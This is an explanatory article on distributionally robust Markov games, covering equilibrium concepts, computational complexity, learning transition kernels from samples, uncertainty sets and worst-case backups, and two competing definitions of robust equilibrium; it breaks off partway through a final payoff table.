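# Distributionally robust Markov games: learning worst-case equilibria from samples, and what formal verification adds

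## Markov games, equilibria and estimated models

A Markov game is a mathematical model of several decision-makers who act simultaneously, over many steps, in a world that changes in response to their joint actions. Researchers have used such models for pricing, fisheries, board games and self-driving cars. The players plan with a description of how the world responds, which usually comes from measurements or a simulator and so is a little wrong. In a *distributionally robust* Markov game, each player accounts for this error by fixing a set of descriptions that might be true and looking for the behaviour that works best under the worst of them. The game is called distributionally robust because the players are uncertain about the probability distributions over what happens next.

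Researchers in reinforcement learning and formal verification both study Markov games, and they start from the same definitions. In reinforcement learning, where programs learn behaviour from rewards, researchers estimate a model of the game from samples and then compute an equilibrium, which is a stable arrangement among the players. In formal verification, researchers compute guarantees for games whose probabilities are known only to lie within a given set.

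### States, policies and best responses

*Sample-Efficient Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in the Face of Environmental Uncertainty* (Shi, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2024) defines a Markov game with S states, n players, and a horizon of H steps. Player i has A_i actions. At each step all players choose at once, and their choices make up the joint action **a**. Player i then receives a reward r_i(s, **a**), where s is the current state, and the next state is s′ with probability P(s′ | s, **a**). The table P of these probabilities is the transition kernel, and each row gives the next-state probabilities for one state and one joint action. P and the rewards may also change from step to step. Ten players with five actions each have almost ten million joint actions, so P has that many rows for every state. Verification researchers call the same object a concurrent stochastic game, as in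 *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (He and Parker, 2026).

A policy π_i gives player i a probability for each action, in each state and at each step. The value V_i is the total reward player i can expect when everyone follows the joint policy π and the world follows P. One can compute it backwards from the last step:

V_{i,h}(s) = E_{**a**∼π_h(s)} [ r_{i,h}(s, **a**) + Σ_{s′} P_h(s′ | s, **a**) · V_{i,h+1}(s′) ], with V_{i,H+1} = 0.

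The kernel sits inside this formula, so the same policy has a different value in a different world.

When the other players' policies are fixed, player i faces a one-player planning problem, a Markov decision process. A policy that maximises V_i in this process is a best response.

### Three kinds of equilibrium

A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per player, in which the players randomise independently and each policy is a best response to the others. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) works through the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other. The game has a single state and a single step, so its payoffs fit in a small matrix. Each cell lists Row's payoff first.

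| | Column swerves | Column goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Row swerves** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Row goes straight** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

Row does best to go straight if Column swerves and to swerve if Column goes straight. That gives two Nash equilibria in which exactly one driver swerves, with a joint payoff of 9. In a third, each driver swerves with probability 2/3, so they crash one time in nine. Both actions then have an expected payoff of 14/3, so neither driver gains by changing, and the expected joint payoff is 28/3, about 9.33.

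A mediator can do better. It draws "both swerve" with probability 1/2 and each outcome in which only one driver swerves with probability 1/4, then privately tells each driver only their own action. A driver told to go straight knows the other will swerve, and obeys because going straight earns 7 while swerving earns 6. A driver told to swerve infers that the other will swerve with probability 2/3. Both actions then earn 14/3 on average, so the driver has no reason to disobey. This is a correlated equilibrium because neither driver gains by departing from a recommendation after hearing it. The expected joint payoff is 10.5, and the drivers never crash.

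A coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) has to meet a weaker condition. Before hearing any recommendation, each player must expect to do at least as well by following the scheme as by ignoring it altogether. The two conditions are equivalent in games with two players and two actions each, such as chicken, but they differ in rock-paper-scissors. Suppose the mediator recommends rock to both players, paper to both, or scissors to both, each with probability 1/3. A player who ignores the mediator and always plays one action, such as rock, averages zero, the same as a player who follows the recommendations, so the scheme is a CCE. But a player who hears "rock" knows the opponent is about to play rock, and would win with paper. Because a CCE can include recommendations that no player would follow after hearing them, it is a sensible target only where players commit in advance.

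Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, and every correlated equilibrium is a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE). In a Markov game, a player deviates by switching to another policy, not just another action. Algorithms find approximate equilibria, which are usually judged by the equilibrium gap, the most that any player could gain from any starting state by deviating alone. The gap is zero at an exact equilibrium.

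### Why the weaker notion is easier to compute

Every finite game has a Nash equilibrium, but nobody knows a fast general method for finding one. Roughgarden (2018), in *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics*, explains the obstacle with a path-following problem. The problem involves a network too large to write down, in which every node has at most one arrow in and one arrow out. Two short programs compute the node after and the node before any given one. The search starts at a given node with no arrow in. The path from there must end at another node, but finding that node may mean following the path through exponentially many others.

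PPAD is the class of problems that reduce to this search. Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou, and then Chen, Deng and Teng, proved that computing a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete, even with two players and a small allowed error. A fast algorithm for two-player games would therefore solve every problem in the class quickly. No one has proved that such an algorithm is impossible, and a proof would also settle P versus NP.

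Linear programming can efficiently solve two-player games with exactly opposed payoffs (zero-sum games). Robust games mostly lose this advantage. Shi and colleagues point out that the two players may have different worst-case transition kernels, in which case their worst-case payoffs no longer sum to zero.

For a CCE in a matrix game, let x(**a**) be the probability that the mediator recommends joint action **a**, and let u_i be player i's payoff. The conditions are that the x(**a**) are non-negative, sum to one, and satisfy

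Σ_**a** x(**a**) u_i(**a**) ≥ Σ_**a** x(**a**) u_i(a_i′, **a**_{−i}) for every player i and every fixed action a_i′,

where **a**_{−i} stands for the other players' actions. Every condition is linear in x, and linear programs have fast solvers. A Nash equilibrium would also require x to be a product of independent probabilities, and that destroys the linearity. "Fast" here means relative to the size of the payoff table, which still grows exponentially with the number of players. There is a decentralised route as well: Roughgarden shows that if each player keeps shifting weight towards actions that would have done well so far, the average of their joint play approaches a CCE.

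In a Markov game with a finite horizon, one solves a small program like this at every state, working back from the last step. This method requires recommendations that can change over time. The problem becomes PPAD-hard again in a game with no last step and discounted future rewards if the same recommendation rule must apply at every visit to a state. Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang (2022) proved this in *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* using games where only one player acts in each state, so a mediator has nothing to correlate and a CCE is just a Nash equilibrium. That left some hope that the hardness was specific to such games. Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2026) removed much of that hope in *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* by proving the same hardness for games in which one player controls all the transitions and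 CCEs do not reduce to Nash equilibria in this way.

### Learning the kernel from samples

In a learning problem, the algorithm doesn't know the transition kernel and has to learn from samples. There are three standard assumptions about where these samples come from.

- With a *generative model*, the algorithm has a simulator and can request a sampled next state for any state and joint action it likes.
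- With *recorded data* (the offline setting), it has a fixed log of past play and cannot try anything the log leaves out.
- In *live play* (the online setting), it acts in the game itself, sees only the states that play leads to, and bears the cost of its own experiments.

Of these, the generative model gives the learner the most access to the game, and theorists usually start with it. Shi and colleagues draw N next states for every state s and joint action **a**, and let the estimate P̂(s′ | s, **a**) be the fraction of draws equal to s′. Their algorithm then computes an equilibrium using P̂ in place of the true transition probabilities, allowing for the uncertainty each player has chosen to guard against.

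Sample complexity is the number of samples that is enough to reach a given quality of answer, or the number that any method would need to reach it. The standard guarantee, called "probably approximately correct" (PAC), is that the equilibrium gap of the output is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ over the random draw of samples. In the bound that Shi and colleagues prove, halving ε roughly quadruples the number of samples, while δ enters only through a logarithm, so increasing confidence takes far fewer extra samples than improving accuracy.

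Such a guarantee concerns the nominal kernel P⁰, which produced the samples. More data brings P̂ closer to P⁰ but does not reduce the distance between P⁰ and the kernel of the environment where the players will use their policies.

### The illegal-fishing game

Shi and colleagues built a small game to show how little error it takes. A fisher chooses between legal and illegal fishing while an officer chooses whether to patrol. The state counts the fisher's punishments, from 0 to 100, and at 100 the fisher loses the licence. Each round of illegal fishing brings a punishment with probability p. (Oddly, patrols have no effect on p.)

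Legal fishing costs the fisher 1 per round. Illegal fishing costs 20 if a punishment follows and nothing otherwise. An officer who patrols gets 0 when the fishing is legal; when it is illegal, the officer gets 1 in a round with a punishment and 3 in a round without. An officer who stays home always gets 1. The expected rewards per round, fisher first, are:

| | No patrol | Patrol |
|---|---|---|
| **Legal fishing** | −1, 1 | −1, 0 |
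| **Illegal fishing** | −20p, 1 | −20p, 3 − 2p |

The same expected rewards hold when the count is 100, so the expected future reward is equal from every state and this one matrix determines the players' best choices in every round. The fisher's expected reward is −1 for fishing legally and −20p for fishing illegally, and the two are equal at p = 0.05. In city A, where p = 0.049, illegal fishing gives −0.98, so the fisher chooses it and the officer's best response is to patrol. In city B, where p = 0.051, illegal fishing gives −1.02, so the fisher stays legal and the officer stays home. Each city has a single Nash equilibrium, and both players choose differently in the two cities. The count stays at zero in city B, while the fisher in city A loses the licence after about 2,000 rounds on average.

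A realistic amount of data would not reliably show which side of the threshold a city is on. After 1,000 observed rounds of illegal fishing, the standard error of the estimate of p is about 0.007, seven times the distance from either city to the threshold. Reducing it to 0.001 takes roughly 47,500 rounds.

Measured in rewards, though, the harm is uneven. A fisher who brings city A's policy to city B loses only 0.02 per round, while an officer who relies on city B's model and stays home in city A earns 1 per round instead of about 2.9. The revoked licence, the most striking part of the story, barely affects the rewards.

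In the robust version, each player allows for any p within 0.005 of the nominal figure. City A's fisher plans for p = 0.054, where illegal fishing costs 1.08, and chooses legal fishing. City B's fisher does the same, and both cities reach the same equilibrium of legal fishing and no patrols. Shi and colleagues note that the worst case in this example affects the rewards, not the transitions, so their theorems do not cover this game. The margin also moves the threshold without removing it. Two cities with nominal values of 0.044 and 0.046 would get opposite robust equilibria, since adding 0.005 puts them on either side of 0.05. Worst-case planning does guarantee the fisher a minimum expected payoff for every p in the chosen range.

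### Where the robust game came from

Shapley (1953) introduced the underlying model in *Stochastic Games*. Solan and Vieille (2015), in a retrospective of the same name, call it the first general dynamic model of a game. Shapley proved that an equilibrium exists for two players with opposed interests, and Fink extended the result to many players with arbitrary payoffs. In 1994 Michael Littman proposed Markov games as the framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning, starting with the two-player zero-sum case.

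Worst-case planning developed separately, with one player. In 2005 Garud Iyengar, and independently Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui, studied Markov decision processes in which the planner knows only that the transition kernel lies in a given set. A robust Markov game reduces to this robust Markov decision process when every player but one has a single action. The process can also be seen as a two-player game in which the planner picks an action and then an imaginary opponent, "nature", picks the least favourable distribution the set allows.

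In 2006, Michele Aghassi and Dimitris Bertsimas applied worst-case reasoning to one-shot games in which players know only that the payoffs lie in a given set. Erim Kardeş, Fernando Ordóñez and Randolph Hall combined the two lines of work in 2011. They proved that robust stochastic games have equilibria under mild assumptions, and applied the model to controlling queues.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2020) brought that model into multi-agent learning in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty*. They were motivated by autonomous car racing, where policies trained in simulation often did badly on real tracks. They gave each player its own adversarial nature and proved that an equilibrium exists when both rewards and transitions are uncertain. Their algorithms treat only the rewards as uncertain and assume the transitions are known. Their learning rule converges under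 restrictive conditions, and they did not say how many samples it needs.

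## Specifying the worst case: uncertainty sets and how to compute with them

Planning for the worst case requires deciding which kernels to treat as possible. Researchers nearly always decide this separately for each row of the nominal kernel, choosing a set of distributions around that row that a player should guard against. Finding the worst case then requires only a small minimisation for each row.

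### Sets around a single row

Let p be the nominal row and q a row that might be true instead. The examples use three next states with p = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). The right-hand column of the table shows how large each set must be to include q = (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), which moves probability 0.1 from the first state to the third.

| Set | Condition on q | Size needed to include (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
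| Total variation (TV) ball | Half the sum of the absolute changes is at most ρ | 0.1 |
| L1 ball | The sum of the absolute changes is at most α | 0.2 |
| Kullback–Leibler (KL) ball | Σ q ln(q/p) ≤ ρ | 0.032 |
| Chi-square ball | Σ (q − p)²/p ≤ ρ | 0.07 |
| Wasserstein ball | The cheapest way to turn p into q costs at most ρ, where cost is probability moved times distance | 0.2, if the states lie on a line one unit apart |
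| Contamination set | q = (1 − θ)p + θr for some distribution r | 0.2 |
| Intervals | Each entry of q lies between a lower and an upper bound | ±0.1 |

Shi and colleagues list most of these distances as candidates and then work with total variation, which is the amount of probability that has to move, or half the L1 distance. KL and chi-square measure each change relative to p, so a shift towards a rare state uses up more of the radius than an equal shift towards a common one. Wasserstein distance accounts for how far apart the states are, which makes sense when they are positions in space and a small slip is more plausible than a large jump.

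In a contamination set, outcomes follow the model with probability 1 − θ and can be anything otherwise. The set needs θ = 0.2 here because the first entry of q cannot fall below 0.5(1 − θ).

A radius is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which distance it uses. A TV ball of radius 0.1 is just large enough to include this q, while a KL ball of the same radius extends well beyond it.

### The worst-case backup for one row

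Suppose the three next states have continuation values u = (10, 6, 0), meaning the total reward a player can expect from each of them onwards. Under the nominal row the average is 5 + 1.8 + 0 = 6.8. The worst-case backup is the lowest average that the set allows. For a TV ball it is

T_ρ(p, u) = min Σ q(s′) u(s′), over all distributions q within TV distance ρ of p.

An adversary with a budget of 0.1 lowers the average most by moving 0.1 of probability from the best state to the worst. The row becomes (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), with an average of 4 + 1.8 + 0 = 5.8. With a budget of 0.6, the adversary would empty the first state and take another 0.1 from the second, reaching (0, 0.2, 0.8), with an average of 1.2. *Breaking the Joint Action Space Dependence in Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, 2026) proves that this method gives the minimum for every row and every radius.

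The second method replaces the search over distributions with a search over a single number c. It caps all continuation values at c, averages them under the nominal row, and subtracts ρc. When the lowest value is zero, as here, the formula is

T_ρ(p, u) = max over c of { Σ p(s′) min(u(s′), c) − ρc }.

(Otherwise one subtracts the lowest value from u first and adds it back at the end.) Every c gives a valid lower bound. Capping can only reduce an average, and moving ρ of probability changes the average of a quantity between 0 and c by at most ρc. The best c gives a bound that matches the row found by hand. The expression is a straight line between neighbouring values of u, so only c = 0, 6 and 10 need checking:

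- c = 0 gives 0.
- c = 6 gives 0.5 × 6 + 0.3 × 6 − 0.6 = 4.2.
- c = 10 gives 6.8 − 1 = 5.8.

The maximum is 5.8 again. With ρ = 0.6, the best cap drops to c = 6, which gives 4.8 − 3.6 = 1.2. The best cap equals the value of the state where the adversary's budget runs out.

For TV balls, the direct search over distributions is a linear program that can be solved by sorting the states by value. Shi and colleagues motivate this dual formula by saying that the difficulty of the direct search grows exponentially with the number of states, which overstates the problem for TV balls. The dual matters more for learning theory, because it expresses the backup through ordinary averages that one can estimate from samples.

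Some other sets have formulas too. Wang gives the contamination backup as (1 − θ) times the nominal average plus θ times the lowest value, which is 6.12 here for θ = 0.1. This is milder than the TV backup because contamination removes probability from all states in proportion and cannot concentrate the removal on the best one. For a chi-square ball small enough that no probability hits zero, the backup is the nominal average minus the square root of ρ times the variance of u. With ρ = 0.07, that is 6.8 − √(0.07 × 14.56), or about 5.79.

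### Probability intervals and the greedy method

Verification researchers usually prefer intervals. In He and Parker's interval games, each transition probability has a lower and an upper bound. They compute the backup with a three-step greedy method that others had developed for single-agent models. Allowing ±0.1 around each probability in the example row gives the bounds 0.4–0.6, 0.2–0.4 and 0.1–0.3.

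1. Set every probability to its lower bound. That uses 0.7 and leaves 0.3 to hand out.
2. Go through the states from the lowest value to the highest and raise each to its upper bound while the budget lasts. The third state takes 0.2 and reaches 0.3.
3. Give what is left to the next state in line. The second state takes the last 0.1 and also reaches 0.3, while the first stays at 0.4.

The row is (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) and the backup is 5.8, the same as for the TV ball. Sorting is the slowest part, so the running time grows like S log S.

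The interval and TV sets match because there are only three next states. Changes to three probabilities sum to zero, so the largest change must balance the other two combined, and its size equals the total amount moved. Limiting each change to ±0.1 is then the same as limiting the total to 0.1. With four next states, two probabilities can rise by 0.1 while the other two fall by 0.1, for a total of 0.2. For example, if four equally likely states have values 10, 6, 2 and 0, the nominal average is 4.5. The TV adversary moves 0.1 from the first state to the last, which lowers the average to 3.5. The interval adversary can also move 0.1 from the second state to the third, which lowers it to 3.1. Every row in the TV ball still satisfies the intervals, so the interval set is strictly larger, and the difference grows with the number of next states.

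### Rectangularity: from rows to a whole kernel

The definition of the uncertainty set must also specify whether the adversary may choose each row of the kernel independently. If it may, the set is (s, a)-rectangular, which in a game means it is a product of separate sets, one for each state and joint action (and for each step, if the kernel changes with time).

*Robust Markov Decision Processes*, a survey by Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), illustrates the alternatives with a small model in which a planner chooses between actions a and b in one state and has no choice elsewhere. If each uncertain probability ranges freely over its own interval, the set is (s, a)-rectangular. If the probability under b must always be twice the probability under a, the two rows of that state depend on each other, but rows of different states remain independent, so the set is s-rectangular. For such sets,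 theorists usually assume that the adversary commits to the transition probabilities before seeing the action. If the same number also governs a transition in another state, the set is not rectangular at all.

Real uncertainty often looks like this last case. In the illegal-fishing game, one unknown p governs punishments at every count. A rectangular set would let the adversary use a different p for each count and each joint action, so it would protect against many models that nobody considers plausible. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) describes the general trade-off: fewer restrictions on the adversary make the robust value more conservative but the problem easier to solve.

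Rectangularity makes the worst case much easier to compute. In 2013 Wolfram Wiesemann, Daniel Kuhn and Berç Rustem showed that without it, computing the worst case is hard even for one fixed policy. As *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets* (2023) restates the result, deciding whether the worst-case value exceeds a given threshold is strongly NP-hard, even if the set is a convex polyhedron. However, *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) shows that the hardness result does not apply to sets bounded by an Lp norm, and gives an efficient evaluation method for them. But *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) proves that, in general, only s-rectangular and (s, a)-rectangular sets allow the usual recursion over states.

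Good policies can also become more complicated. Grand-Clément (2026), in lecture notes also titled *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, covers this problem with a three-state example, which is slightly modified here. From the start state, action 1 leads to a good state with probability p and to a bad state otherwise, and action 2 does the reverse. The good state gives a reward of 1, the bad state gives 0, and both lead back to the start. Suppose p is either 0 or 1, and its value is unknown but never changes.

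- A planner without memory can do no better than toss a coin, and earns 1/2 per round on average.
- A planner with memory tries one action, learns p from the result, and earns 1 in every later round.
- A calculation that treats the two rows separately sends both actions to the bad state and returns a value of 0.

Rectangularity would make the third answer correct by definition. It would also remove any benefit from remembering the past, since the planner could learn nothing about one action from the outcomes of the other.

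### A separate adversary for each player

In Shi and colleagues' model, player i has its own radius ρ_i and puts a ball of that radius around every row of the nominal kernel. Each player then faces its own adversary, so a game with n players becomes one with 2n. Players may want different amounts of protection, but their adversaries can differ even when all the radii are equal.

Suppose two players in the running example have exactly opposed interests, with continuation values (10, 6, 0) and (−10, −6, 0). With ρ = 0.1, the first player's adversary moves probability from the first state to the third, which gives a robust value of 5.8. The second player's adversary moves it the other way, to (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), which gives −7.8. Robust games lose their zero-sum structure in this way: the two robust values sum to −2, although the payoffs sum to zero under every kernel. Each value is a valid guarantee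 for its player, but no single kernel produces both. In zero-sum games, He and Parker avoid the problem by using only one adversary, which sides with the second player.

With rectangular sets, one can compute player i's robust value for a fixed joint policy π backwards from the last step, just as in an ordinary Markov game:

V_{i,h}(s) = E_{**a**∼π_h(s)} [ r_{i,h}(s, **a**) + T_{ρ_i}( P⁰_h(· | s, **a**), V_{i,h+1} ) ], with V_{i,H+1} = 0.

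The recursion is the standard one, with the worst-case backup T in place of the nominal average over next states. It works because each row of the kernel appears in exactly one minimisation, and lowering a continuation value never raises the value of an earlier state. Choosing the worst row in each minimisation therefore gives the worst kernel overall. Wang proves that a single kernel attains the minimum for all states and steps at once.

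The worst case must be computed for each joint action before averaging, because the adversary responds to the joint action that the players actually draw. In an example of Wang's, two joint actions are equally likely, and the radius is 1/2. One action leads with certainty to a state worth 0 and the other to a state worth 1. Their backups are 0 and 1/2, which average 1/4. Averaging the rows first would give (0.5, 0.5), whose backup is 0. The correct value is higher because the adversary can't make the first action any worse, and can't use that action's share of the budget on the second. Some researchers centre the uncertainty set on the averaged row, which makes the set depend on the other players' policies.

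The recursion also implies that a positive radius limits how much robust values can differ between states over a long game. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1. The adversary can send a fraction ρ_i of the transition probability from any state to the worst one, so each backup multiplies the spread between the best and worst values by at most 1 − ρ_i, and each new reward adds at most 1. Wang's calculation bounds the spread by 1 + (1 − ρ_i) + (1 − ρ_i)² + …, which is at most min{H, 1/ρ_i}. With 100 steps and ρ_i = 0.1, the robust values of any two states differ by at most 10, while ordinary values could differ by 100. The largest of these limits over all players, D = max_i min{H, 1/ρ_i}, appears in the sample bounds for learning.

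### Unseen next states and changes over time

Suppose we add a fourth state, a crash with a continuation value of −10 and a nominal probability of zero. If the adversary can move probability to any state (the full simplex), it moves its 0.1 from the best state to the crash, and the TV backup falls from 5.8 to 4.8. If it can use only next states with positive nominal probability, the backup stays at 5.8.

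Shi and colleagues use the full simplex, as does Wang. The 1/ρ_i bound on the spread depends on this choice, since the adversary must be able to reach the worst state from every row. However, each player then plans for jumps that may be physically impossible, and in live play the learner may never see the states that matter most. KL and chi-square balls rule such jumps out automatically, because both distances are infinite when q gives weight to a state that p excludes.

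In their interval games, He and Parker impose the stricter requirement that every kernel in the set have exactly the same possible transitions, so the adversary cannot add or remove any. Robust dynamic programming relies on this in games without a fixed last step, where an event can eventually happen if its probability is tiny but not if it is zero. The guarantees therefore cover errors in the probabilities but not transitions that the modeller left out.

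A next state with true probability 0.001 has about a 37% chance of never appearing in 1,000 samples. If it never appears, the empirical estimate P̂ assigns it zero probability, and a KL ball around P̂ excludes the true row, however large its radius.

The set must also specify whether the adversary picks one kernel permanently or may change it during play. With (s, a)-rectangular sets, this usually makes no difference to the value. In a game with no last step, a state has the same continuation value at every visit, so the same row is the worst one each time, and He and Parker prove for zero-sum interval games that the adversary needs no memory. In a game with H steps, the worst row can change as the end approaches, so Shi and colleagues and Wang both let the adversary choose a separate row at each step. Wang shows that, with such a set, the adversary gains nothing from waiting to see the history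 and the current joint action. The guarantee therefore covers an environment that drifts or reacts to the players. A player who is sure that the environment is unknown but fixed must still guard against such changes.

### Choosing the radius

A radius can cover either the error from estimating P̂ with a limited number of samples or a real difference between the environment that produced the samples and the one where the players will use their policies.

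Statistics provides a radius for the first job. He and Parker (2026), in *Robust PAC Learning of Concurrent Stochastic Games*, use an inequality that Tsachy Weissman and colleagues published in 2003. After n independent samples from one row, the L1 distance between the estimated and true rows is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

α = √( (2/n) · ln( (2^S − 2)/δ ) ).

The term 2^S − 2 counts all groups of states except the empty group and the group of all states. L1 distance is twice the largest error in the probability of any group, so the bound has to hold for every group at once. With 1,000 samples, four states and δ = 0.001, the logarithm is ln(14,000) ≈ 9.55, and α is about 0.138, which is a TV radius of about 0.069.

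Four times as much data halves the radius. More states increase it, so with 100 states and everything else unchanged, α is about 0.39. The bound covers only one row. Dividing δ by 16 covers all 16 rows of a game with four states and four joint actions, which raises α to about 0.157. A learner that checks its sets repeatedly as data arrive has to divide δ further.

Small errors in the rows can still produce large errors in the value. He and Parker show that an L1 error of α in every row changes a player's expected total reward by at most ½ · R · H² · α, where R is the largest possible reward per step and H is the number of steps. The bound grows with H² because the error in the predicted distribution over states can grow by α at each step and affects every later reward. With R = 1, ten steps and α = 0.157, the bound is 7.85 in a game where a player can earn at most 10. Reducing the bound to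 0.1 would take about six million samples per row. The true error will usually be far smaller, but a guarantee based on this bound has to allow for the worst case.

More simulator data does not reduce the radius needed to cover the difference between the simulator and deployment, so a set that should contain the real kernel must allow for both this difference and the estimation error. If the deployment row may differ from the simulator's by 0.1 in total variation, and the estimate of the simulator's row may be off by 0.069, the ball around P̂ needs a radius of 0.169.

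Learning theorems for robust Markov games use the uncertainty set to cover either sampling error or the deployment difference, not both. Shi et al. and Wang keep ρ_i fixed, centre the ball on an estimate from samples of the nominal kernel, and count sampling error towards the equilibrium gap ε, so ρ_i covers only the deployment difference. In He and Parker's learning method, the sets cover sampling error and shrink as data arrive, and the guarantee applies to the game that the learner sampled.

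Theorists say little about how to choose a radius for deployment. Shi and colleagues call the uncertainty set "prescribed" and let each player's robustness preferences determine its size, while Wang takes ρ_i as a known input. The margin in Shi and colleagues' fishing example comfortably exceeds the difference between the two cities, but a designer would rarely know the second city's number in advance. A single radius for all rows is also crude, since some transitions may carry over perfectly from the simulator and others hardly at all.

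A radius that seems small for one step can have a drastic effect over a whole game. With ρ = 0.01 and 100 steps, the adversary has up to a 63% chance of diverting play at least once. Sample bounds give no reason to choose a smaller radius, because they measure how much data is needed and not how much performance is lost. In Shi and colleagues' bound, a larger radius can even reduce the number of samples needed, since it makes the states' values more alike. At ρ = 1, if the adversary can choose any distribution in the full simplex, every joint action has the same continuation value, and each player maximises only its immediate reward.

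## Choosing which robust equilibrium to ask for

In an equilibrium, no player gains by deviating. What counts as a gain is clear in an ordinary Markov game but not in one with a set of possible kernels, because a deviation may help a player under some kernels and hurt them under others. Reinforcement learning researchers score each policy under the kernel that is worst for it. The verification researchers He and Parker compare the original policy and the deviation under the same kernel, and require that the deviation gain nothing under any kernel in the set. Both groups call their condition a "robust Nash equilibrium", but the two conditions are not equivalent.

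### Two definitions

Let V_i(π, P) be player i's expected total reward from a given starting state when the players follow the joint policy π and the state transitions follow the kernel P. Let U_i be player i's uncertainty set, and let (π_i′, π_{−i}) be the joint policy in which player i switches to π_i′ and the others keep their part of π.

In a *worst-case equilibrium*, the players randomise independently, and for every player i, every deviation π_i′ and every starting state,

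min_{P∈U_i} V_i((π_i′, π_{−i}), P) ≤ min_{P∈U_i} V_i(π, P).

The two minima are taken separately, so the kernel that minimizes the deviation's value may differ from the one that minimizes π's value. The equilibrium gap of a robust game is the largest amount by which the left side exceeds the right, over all players, deviations and starting states. Shi and colleagues bound this gap in their learning theorem, counting rewards from the first step. *Roping in Uncertainty* (McMahan, Artiglio and Xie, 2024) also imposes the condition at every later step. This stricter condition rules out policies that pass the test only because play never reaches the states where a player would want to deviate.

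In an *every-kernel equilibrium*, all players share one set U, and

V_i((π_i′, π_{−i}), P) − V_i(π, P) ≤ ε

for every player, every deviation, every state and every kernel P in U. This is He and Parker's Definition 7, and ε = 0 gives the exact version. The same kernel now appears on both sides of the comparison.

An every-kernel equilibrium is always a worst-case equilibrium with the same ε. To prove this, let P\* be the kernel in U that is worst for player i under π. For any deviation,

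min_P V_i((π_i′, π_{−i}), P) ≤ V_i((π_i′, π_{−i}), P\*) ≤ V_i(π, P\*) + ε = min_P V_i(π, P) + ε.

The first step holds because a minimum is no larger than the value at any one kernel. The second uses the every-kernel condition at P\*, and the last follows from the choice of P\*. If the players have different sets, the argument still works as long as the condition holds on each player's own set.

### A gamble against a sure payoff

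The converse fails even with one player. Suppose action A gives 1 with a probability p between 0.4 and 0.6, and 0 otherwise, while action B always gives 0.45. A player who chooses A with probability x gets xp + 0.45(1 − x) on average. In the worst case, p = 0.4, this equals 0.45 − 0.05x, so the player maximizes the worst-case average by always playing B (x = 0).

But B is not the best choice under every kernel. If p = 0.6, switching to A gains 0.15. Always playing A fails as well, since B is better by 0.05 when p = 0.4. A mixture loses to one of the pure actions at each end of the range:

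- At p = 0.6, switching to A gains 0.15(1 − x).
- At p = 0.4, switching to B gains 0.05x.

One of these gains falls as x rises and the other grows, so their maximum is smallest where they are equal, at x = 0.75. Both gains are 0.0375 there. No policy achieves a smaller ε, so no exact every-kernel equilibrium exists.

| Policy | Lowest expected payoff | Payoff if p = 0.5 | Largest gain from switching |
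|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| A with probability 0.75 | 0.4125 | 0.4875 | 0.0375 |
| Always A | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

With one player, the smallest ε is what decision theorists call minimax regret. The player minimises the largest extra payoff they could have earned by choosing differently. Always playing B has the highest guaranteed payoff and also the highest regret in the table.

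### A payoff floor or stability

If the true kernel lies in the uncertainty sets and the other players keep to their policies, a worst-case equilibrium guarantees player i at least its robust value on average, and no other policy would guarantee it more. Players may still have good reasons to leave the equilibrium. Someone who always plays B and then discovers that p is 0.6 will switch to A, and in a game with several players, one such switch can leave the others with less than their robust values.

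An every-kernel equilibrium is an ε-Nash equilibrium of the true game, whichever kernel in the set is the true one. Even a player who learns the kernel exactly can gain at most ε by deviating. The profile also has a floor, but it can be lower (0.4125 against 0.45 in the example).

Stability matters most when the players have different owners who keep learning about the environment after deployment. A player who cannot revise its policy after deployment benefits more from the higher worst-case payoff.

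### Do the notions coincide in zero-sum games?

He and Parker write that in zero-sum games every-kernel equilibria coincide with robust optimal strategies. A robust optimal strategy for player 1 secures the value of the game, the highest payoff player 1 can guarantee when nature sides with player 2. If the claim were true, nobody would have to choose between a floor and stability in zero-sum games.

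The gamble above is a counterexample. Suppose we add a second player who has only one action and whose payoff is the opposite of player 1's, and "winning" means reaching a goal state. Action A reaches the goal with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6, and B reaches it with probability 0.45. Replacing 0.45 with a very narrow interval around it would not affect the argument. This is a zero-sum interval game of the kind He and Parker study. B guarantees player 1 a payoff of 0.45, and no other strategy guarantees as much, so B is robust optimal. But if A's probability is 0.6, player 1 gains 0.15 by switching to A, so B is not part of an every-kernel equilibrium. The game has no exact every-kernel equilibrium.

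The mistake is in one direction of a proof in Appendix B.4 of the paper's January 2026 version. He and Parker convert the interval game into an ordinary zero-sum game in which player 2 also makes nature's choices. They then argue that a profile is an every-kernel equilibrium exactly when its counterpart is a Nash equilibrium of the converted game. Their proof that an every-kernel equilibrium gives a Nash equilibrium is sound, and uses the same kind of inequality as the proof above. For the converse, they suppose that a deviation gains under some kernel P and conclude that player 1 could have secured more than the value of the game. This doesn't follow, because the payoff a deviation secures is its payoff under the kernel that is worst for it, and a gain under P need not raise that payoff. In the example, A gains at p = 0.6 but guarantees only 0.4.

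This means that the strategies He and Parker compute for zero-sum games may be unstable in the true game, although the accompanying values remain valid guarantees for player 1. For games without opposed interests, their algorithm tests the every-kernel condition separately, so it does not rely on the faulty step.

They need that test because they use yet another kind of adversary in those games, a single nature player who minimises the players' *total* payoff. One of their examples shows how this can go wrong. In the table, p can be anything from 0.2 to 0.4, and player 1's payoff is listed first.

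| | Player 2 plays X | Player 2 plays Y |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 plays X** | 1, 1 | 0.2, 0.2 |
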